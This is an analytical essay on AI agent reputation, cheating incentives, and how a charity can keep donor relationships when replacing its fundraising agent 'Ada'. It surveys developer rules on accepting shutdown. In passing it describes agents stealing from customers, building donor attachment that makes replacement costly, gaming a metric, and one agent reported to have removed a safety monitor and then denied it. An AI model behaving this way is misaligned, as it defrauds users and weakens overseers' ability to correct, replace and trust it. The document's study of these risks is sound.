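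### How future business changes the answer

The calculation so far leaves out the business that a cheat loses later. Let β be what a dollar in the next period is worth today. Suppose that reputations change so slowly that an honest agent keeps its current business indefinitely, while a cheat who starts again is stuck with business of 0.01. With no stake, honest work is worth fv / (1 − β) in total, and cheating is worth

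θv − kR + β × f × 0.01 / (1 − β)

If β is 0.8, honest work is worth 0.25v and cheating is worth about 0.5v − 0.2, so cheating is better for the agent only if v is above 0.79. The threshold was 0.44 when the agent ignored the future. If β is 0.95, honest work is worth v, and cheating is never better.

At the other extreme, an agent that cheats might regain its whole reputation by the next period. Cheating would then not affect its future, so the threshold would return to 0.44 however much the agent cared about the future. Fake ratings bring the registries closer to this extreme. A hundred of them cost about 27 cents on Base, although they would not work on a customer who insists on proof of payment.

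A better reputation therefore increases both the value of staying honest and the gain from cheating. When reputations change slowly and there is no stake, the gain from cheating grows faster if θ, the share the agent can steal once, is larger than f / (1 − β), the value of earning the fee indefinitely. In the example, the two are equal when β is 0.9. A better reputation makes cheating less attractive when β is higher than that. When β is lower, it makes cheating more attractive, though cheating may still be unprofitable. With β at 0.85, for instance, v would have to exceed about 1.18 for cheating to be profitable.

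An agent's incentive to cheat also depends on how much of its reputation it keeps afterwards. Gatta and colleagues compared agents that had to start again under a new identity after cheating with agents that kept their old identity and long record but had a lower rating. Cheating was generally profitable in fewer situations when the agent had to start again. A registry that lets a long record outweigh one serious theft could therefore encourage theft.

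The model does not include selling the token, which would give the owner another way to cash in. Suppose the invoice agent brings in business of 0.9 and its retiring owner puts the token up for sale. A buyer who plans to steal once and disappear could pay up to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If β is 0.8, an honest buyer could pay only 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, so the thief would win. If β is 0.95, the honest buyer could pay 0.9 and would outbid the thief.

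These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has yet fitted the model to data from a real market. The model also assumes that whoever decides whether to cheat weighs the gains against the losses. This probably describes a person who holds the secret key better than it describes a language model, since some language models cooperate even when they would gain more by cheating.

### Separate records for separate kinds of work

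A rating is also of little use if it measures the wrong skill. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose *AgentReputation*, which would keep a separate record, or *reputation card*, for each kind of work an agent does. Each card would show how often the agent succeeded, how recently, and how strictly its results were checked. An expert's review would count for more than an automated test.

In their example, a customer needs a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. Two agents apply.

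| | Agent α | Agent β |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging jobs | 500, with 92% successful | 50, with 88% successful |
| Security audits | 10, checked by automated scanners | 30, with 85% successful, checked by experts |

α would probably rank higher on a single overall score. AgentReputation would ignore the debugging jobs and rank β higher, and would either reject α or require a larger stake from it. This is sensible, though with only 30 audits, β's true success rate could easily be 70% or 95%.

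ERC-8004 lets reviewers tag what they are rating, but it doesn't require them to use a tag in the same way. Xiong and colleagues found that some reviewers used the tag "review" for scores out of 5 and others for scores out of 100. AgentReputation would require each record to specify what was checked and how. Chishti and colleagues have not tested the design, and they acknowledge that agents and verifiers could collude and that new agents would struggle to get their first jobs. Keeping a separate card for each kind of work would make the second problem worse, because an established agent would become a newcomer again whenever it tried a new kind.

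Separate cards could also weaken the penalty for cheating. If α steals from a security customer and only its security rating falls, it keeps the income from its debugging work. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, cheating becomes more attractive when more of the agent's reputation survives it. Skill at debugging is weak evidence of skill at security, but a theft in either job is a good reason to distrust the agent in the other. A registry could keep skills on separate cards and show proven dishonesty on all of them.

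### Who answers for the record

Registry operators also have to decide whether a record belongs to the agent alone or to a legally identifiable principal. *The Agent Economy* (2026) favours agents that need no human sponsor and can pledge their reputation as collateral. If such an agent defaulted, the damage to its reputation would not repay the lender.

A known principal can be sued, and may have other business to lose. If this raised the fixed cost of cheating, kR, from 0.2 to 0.5 in the earlier example, cheating in that period would be profitable without a stake only if v were above 1.11, which it cannot reach. Legal responsibility would deter the agent about as well as the deposit did, without locking up any money. This works only if victims can find the principal and afford to pursue the claim, which is doubtful for small jobs. On Base, the median agent in Xiong and colleagues' payment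 data had received 70 cents.

Naming a principal also has drawbacks. Checking identities costs money and excludes people with good reasons to stay anonymous. If the principal closes down, a capable agent's record may become useless even if someone else takes over the agent.

An agent's public record can survive a platform ban even if it is tied to the agent's principal. After DEV banned samiopenlife, the agent could have used a public record in its principal's name on another site as easily as an anonymous one. The advantage of a record tied only to the agent is that the agent can keep its standing when it changes principals or has none.

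Several proposals would tie agents more closely to people. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) includes the rule that "every agent MUST have a human owner", but concedes that the blockchain cannot enforce it. The registry records only a wallet, whose secret key could belong to a company, a thief or another program. Under a draft standard described in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, a verified principal would give an agent limited authority, with an end date and a spending cap. Xiong and colleagues suggest limiting how much each principal can influence ratings, because limits on each wallet fail when one person can open thousands.

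An agent that held the only key to its own token would control its reputation in the sense used for Ada's accounts. Its principal could stop paying for it but could not take away its number or its ratings. If someone else agreed to run the agent, it could keep using both.

A more immediate problem for an agent like Ada is that the vendor might register it. If the charity then changed vendors, the old vendor would keep Ada's number and every rating from the charity's donors, and could use both for a fundraiser working for someone else.

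## Ways to keep contacts and reputation with the human principal

A charity can prevent a vendor from keeping Ada's ratings by registering Ada with a wallet whose key the charity holds. Most other measures for keeping Ada's relationships also work best if the charity takes them before Ada writes its first letter.

### Accounts and records in the charity's name

The easiest measure is to open every account in the charity's name. The charity registers the email domain, phone number and social media profiles, gives the recovery details to two staff members, and gives Ada login access that the charity can withdraw at any time. This takes perhaps a day's work and protects the accounts from the vendor, a departing employee and the agent. The platform can still close a profile, as LinkedIn closed Kyle Law's, so the charity should also invite followers to join its own mailing list.

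To protect the contact record, the vendor contract should give the charity the full text of every conversation in a format that another system can read, and bar the vendor from training a shared model on donors' letters. The vendor may charge more, and the charity will have more private information to look after. The donor who told Ada about her husband's operation, for example, may not want the whole office to know.

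OpenAI covers a similar problem in its *Model Spec*, its public document on how its models should behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example from the October 2026 version in which a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. The model should also distinguish what someone said from what it inferred, and a single request from a lasting preference. These are good rules for donor notes too, as a successor can do more with "asked on 3 March not to be phoned this month" than with "dislikes phone calls".

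### The name on the letters

If the letters come from the charity instead of from Ada, more of the donors' trust should go to a name that the charity will always have. But some donors may be less willing to reply to an organisation than to a named correspondent, and the charity takes the blame for every mistake. A compromise is to sign as "Ada, the charity's AI assistant" and write from an address for the role, such as donors@.

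A charity that wants a stronger character can keep the persona when it changes the model. It needs the rights to Ada's name, face and voice, and a written description of Ada's manner with sample letters. Before a switch, staff can give the new model 50 old letters from donors and compare its replies with Ada's. This takes a few days and may rule out a cheaper model that gets the tone wrong.

The new Ada should not pretend to remember anything missing from its notes. A popular persona would also be hard to give up, as Neuro-sama would be for Vedal.

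### A human colleague, rotation and a planned handover

Introducing a member of staff early gives a donor someone else to trust if Ada disappears. If a colleague spends two hours a year on a donor, at $30 an hour, and the charity replaces Ada after three years, the introduction has cost $180. For a donor who gives $6,000 a year, that is worth spending if it lowers the chance of losing one year's gift by more than three percentage points. For a donor who gives $50 a year, it costs more than the gift it might save. The colleague may also resign, so a large donor should know at least two people at the charity.

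Rotation means changing the agent on a schedule, before donors become strongly attached to it. In Oberman's worked example, an adviser had no reason to build reliance in sessions of 15 rounds or fewer. If Ada writes once a month, the charity would have to change agents every 15 months. Rotation only works if the outgoing agent gains nothing from its successor's results. If the developer rewards both agents for their combined approval, they again have a reason to build reliance.

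Frequent rotation is expensive, since replacing Ada cost $20,000 in the earlier example. Changing the agent for only 50 typical donors would cost about $2,000, and the charity would learn something about the loss before a vendor forced it to change the agent for every donor at once.

In a planned handover, the old and new systems run side by side for about a month. Staff introduce the new agent, and the old one lists any promises it has yet to keep. In the AI Village, agents wrote long handover notes that their successors seldom read, so the charity should test the notes. It could ask the new agent ten questions about particular donors and check the answers against the old letters. A planned handover protects the parts of a relationship that someone can write down. However, the charity pays double fees for the month, and donors may complain or stop giving when they hear about the change.

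Some vendors give little notice, so Ada should keep its records current all year. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced, had a similar rule for actions that are hard to undo. The model had to prepare for a sudden shutdown, for instance by backing up its work and documenting what it had done.

### What developers require of their models

The charity can also choose a model whose developer tries to train it not to seek influence. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company's models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

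The most relevant addition to OpenAI's Model Spec requires GPT to cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it. Neither users nor companies building on the model can override this rule. GPT must not obstruct those people directly or indirectly, and it must accept that it can be wrong even when it is confident. If it disagrees with a decision, it can raise the matter through a proper channel. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) compares the rule with the previous version, which already barred models from making it a goal to escape shutdown.

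If Ada ran on GPT, this rule would bar it from asking donors to protest against its replacement, but it could still tell the charity that several donors would be upset. The rule also covers people's control over future models, so Ada could not use its handover notes to help its successor avoid supervision. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, GPT also must not get around a restriction by delegating, so Ada could not have another agent write to the donors for it.

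A limit on how many contacts an agent may collect is harder to define. In the 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI barred its models from accumulating data, credentials or "other resources" except as a means of following their instructions, and required explicit authorisation for acquiring resources. A mailing list is data, and a following is arguably a resource. But a fundraiser's job is to find donors, so the charity has already authorised much of what an agent seeking influence would do first. The rule would prohibit only collection beyond that job, such as gathering the addresses of people whom the charity has no reason to contact.

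GPT now needs explicit and specific permission before it affects other people more negatively than social norms allow. Under such a rule, the AI Village's agents would probably have had to ask before sending hundreds of unwanted thank-you emails. But OpenAI also now lets users override its general principle on side effects, which nobody could override before. Mowshowitz regrets this change, although it made no practical difference according to the AI model he consulted. The permission rule gives strangers limited protection, because a principal who wants to send unwelcome emails can give permission.

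Under another new principle, GPT should encourage users' contact with other people and not replace their relationships, as far as this fits the users' own goals. The principle applies to Ada's donors if the vendor's system passes on their letters as messages from a user, but if the letters arrive as documents for Ada to process, the donors may count only as outsiders.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character. The version Anthropic published in January 2026 says Claude should not seek or keep power in unauthorised ways or undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down. It also says people may rely on Claude if they would endorse this on reflection. Under that standard, Ada would have to guess whether a lonely donor would be glad that it remembered the operation or would feel used on learning that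 it had a fundraising target.

Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* reports that a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. An agent that lost its Reddit account would therefore have to miss its target rather than open another account against Reddit's rules. The draft had not yet shaped any model's training, and Microsoft plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

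All three documents describe how the developers want their models to behave, but a model may behave differently. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the spec. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week before the update, OpenAI had reported that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. Ada would face a difficult case if a donor asked, in the week before its replacement, how it was doing, because an honest answer might start a protest that Ada did not intend.

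### Reputation in a framework for delegation

A principal needs to know more than an agent's record before giving it work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as handing over authority and responsibility along with the task, with clear limits and some basis for trust. It proposes a framework for people and AI agents who delegate to one another.

A reputation score summarises an agent's past work, but whoever delegates a task also needs to know the agent's present condition, including its workload, its budget, how much more text it can take in, and which other agents it has passed work to. An agent with an excellent record may be a poor choice if it has taken on too much. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the assessment to continue while the agent works.

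A task requires less trust when its result is easier to check. A stranger can supply a mathematical proof because a program can verify it, but open-ended research needs a trusted agent or expensive supervision. The framework calls for dividing a task into parts small enough to check before assigning them.

For Ada's charity, one agent could keep the notes, another could draft the letters, and a person could send them. The donor would then have no single agent to become attached to. Staff can't check whether a donor feels well treated after a year of letters the way they can check the name and amount in a single letter. Dividing the work also adds coordination overhead, which Tomašev and colleagues accept can exceed the value of a short, low-stakes task.

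The best time for a human check is just before sending. Under the framework, an email to an outsider is irreversible, unlike a draft, and needs stricter controls. Checking 500 letters a month at one minute each would take a staff member 8 hours and 20 minutes. At $30 an hour, that costs $3,000 a year, or 3% of the $100,000 that Ada raises.

Checks also matter because an instruction can change as it passes from one agent to the next. Suppose the charity asks for more gifts from people who have stopped donating. The vendor's planning agent rewrites this as "stress the urgency", and the writing agent tells an elderly widow that a shelter will close without her. Each agent did roughly what the one before it had asked. Tomašev and colleagues warn that harm can pass down such chains when agents comply with any request that breaks no explicit rule. They want agents to question an ambiguous request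 or refer it to a person.

In their framework, whoever delegates a task should be able to change agents partway through, after comparing the benefit with the cost of switching. A charity can include replacement loss in that cost. If a new system would save $12,000 a year but switching would cause a one-time loss of $20,000 in gifts, the switch would pay for itself after 20 months. If the new vendor planned to withdraw its model after 18 months, the charity would lose money overall. Relying on too few agents is also risky, because they can all fail at the same time. A charity that divides its donors between two models has to move only half of them when a provider withdraws one.

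Tomašev and colleagues doubt that central registries of agents' skills and past work will scale. They prefer markets in which agents bid for tasks and prove their skills with digital certificates. This could make agents easier to replace, since a capable newcomer could earn the same certificates in a day but might need a year to build a reputation with customers.

### Disclosure law and fundraising rules

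Disclosure laws can ensure that donors know they are dealing with an AI, but they do less to tell donors whom it works for.

The main rule in the European Union is Article 50 of the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people to tell them they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Ada's vendor would normally have this duty, or the charity if it had built Ada itself. A friendly human face would make it hard to argue that Ada was obviously an AI.

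Article 50 also requires organisations to disclose when an AI wrote text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. They are exempt if a human has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. A campaign group can therefore publish an agent's arguments without a label if a human reviews them and the group takes editorial responsibility. The group's own reputation then suffers if the arguments are false.

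California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of its messages and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Clearly disclosing that the account is a bot avoids liability. The law could cover an AI seller or election campaigner that hid what it was. It may not cover a charity's agent, because a donation is probably not a purchase. It probably wouldn't cover the Zurich accounts on Reddit either, since most of them were trying only to change someone's opinion.

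Charity solicitation rules can apply to the organisations behind an AI fundraiser. Most US states require charities to register before asking the public for money, and many also regulate the companies that charities pay to solicit for them. California's definition of a commercial fundraiser includes people and legal entities that are paid to solicit donations. Ada is neither, but its vendor is a company, so the definition could cover the vendor.

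It is less clear whether the vendor is soliciting donations. A vendor that only supplies software resembles an email provider, but one whose system decides whom to ask, when and for how much looks more like a hired fundraiser and might have to register. The question appears to be untested. Either way, California requires charities to control the fundraising done for their benefit and prohibits deceptive solicitation, so the charity could not safely blame the software if Ada invented a matching gift.

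When a charity pays a company to call donors, the federal Telemarketing Sales Rule also requires the caller to promptly name the charity and say that the call is to ask for a donation. Naming the charity does more than an AI label to attach donors' trust to the principal, because donors learn whom the caller is working for. A similar requirement for emails and texts would place almost no burden on an honest charity.

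### Putting a price on the agent's social capital

Even a charity that follows all these rules may have to choose between raising more money and depending less on its agent. It could compare its plans by subtracting a penalty for the value that would disappear if it replaced the agent:

score = V − λ × (V × replacement loss)

V is the amount a plan raises in a year, and λ (lambda) is the weight the charity gives to each dollar at risk.

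Under plan A, Ada writes long personal letters and raises $120,000, with a replacement loss of 40%, so $48,000 is at risk. Under plan B, she writes in the charity's name and introduces donors to a colleague. This raises $100,000 with a replacement loss of 10%, so $10,000 is at risk.

| λ | Score of plan A | Score of plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $120,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.5 | $96,000 | $95,000 |
| 0.6 | $91,200 | $94,000 |
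| 1 | $72,000 | $90,000 |

The plans tie when λ is about 0.53.

The charity can base λ on the yearly loss it expects for each dollar at risk. This is about p × L dollars, where p is the yearly chance of having to replace the agent and L is the number of years lost donors stay away. With a one-in-three chance of replacement and donors who stay away for two years, λ is 0.67 and plan B is better. If they return after one year, λ is 0.33 and plan A is better. A charity might choose a higher λ if it also worried that devoted donors would make a misbehaving agent harder to switch off, though it couldn't use sales figures to work out how much to add.

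Replacement loss is harder to estimate because it appears only after the agent is replaced. Trying a new agent on 50 donors gives a rough estimate. If a fifth of donors stop giving every year anyway, about 10 of the 50 will stop, and chance will often make that number three higher or lower. If the new agent drove away five more, the charity would have difficulty telling that loss from bad luck. It may also have to wait a year for the result.

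It could look for earlier signs of attachment, such as how many donors greet Ada by name. But if Ada were rewarded for keeping that number low, Ada could stop signing its letters, and donors might still be just as attached to their correspondent.

The penalty also counts losses from skill and attachment equally. Suppose 30 of plan A's 40 percentage points come from Ada writing better letters than its successor would. Only $12,000 is then at risk from attachment. If the penalty covers only attachment, and all of plan B's loss comes from attachment, plan A scores higher when λ is 0.6, with $112,800 against plan B's $94,000. The charity should count both kinds of loss when it budgets, since it loses the money either way, but only attachment when it judges the agent's influence.

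Donors may also become attached to Ada even if it doesn't intend this, perhaps only because it answers quickly and gets their names right. If a developer used the penalty in training, it could punish Ada for good service, and Ada might learn not to ask about the operation. It is safer for the charity to use the penalty to choose between plans. In training, the developer could instead penalise particular actions, such as collecting contacts the job doesn't require or steering donors away from a human colleague. These actions appear in the logs the same day, so people can find them without waiting until Ada is replaced. The charity would still lose some donors who had grown fond of a well-behaved agent, unless they already knew someone else there.
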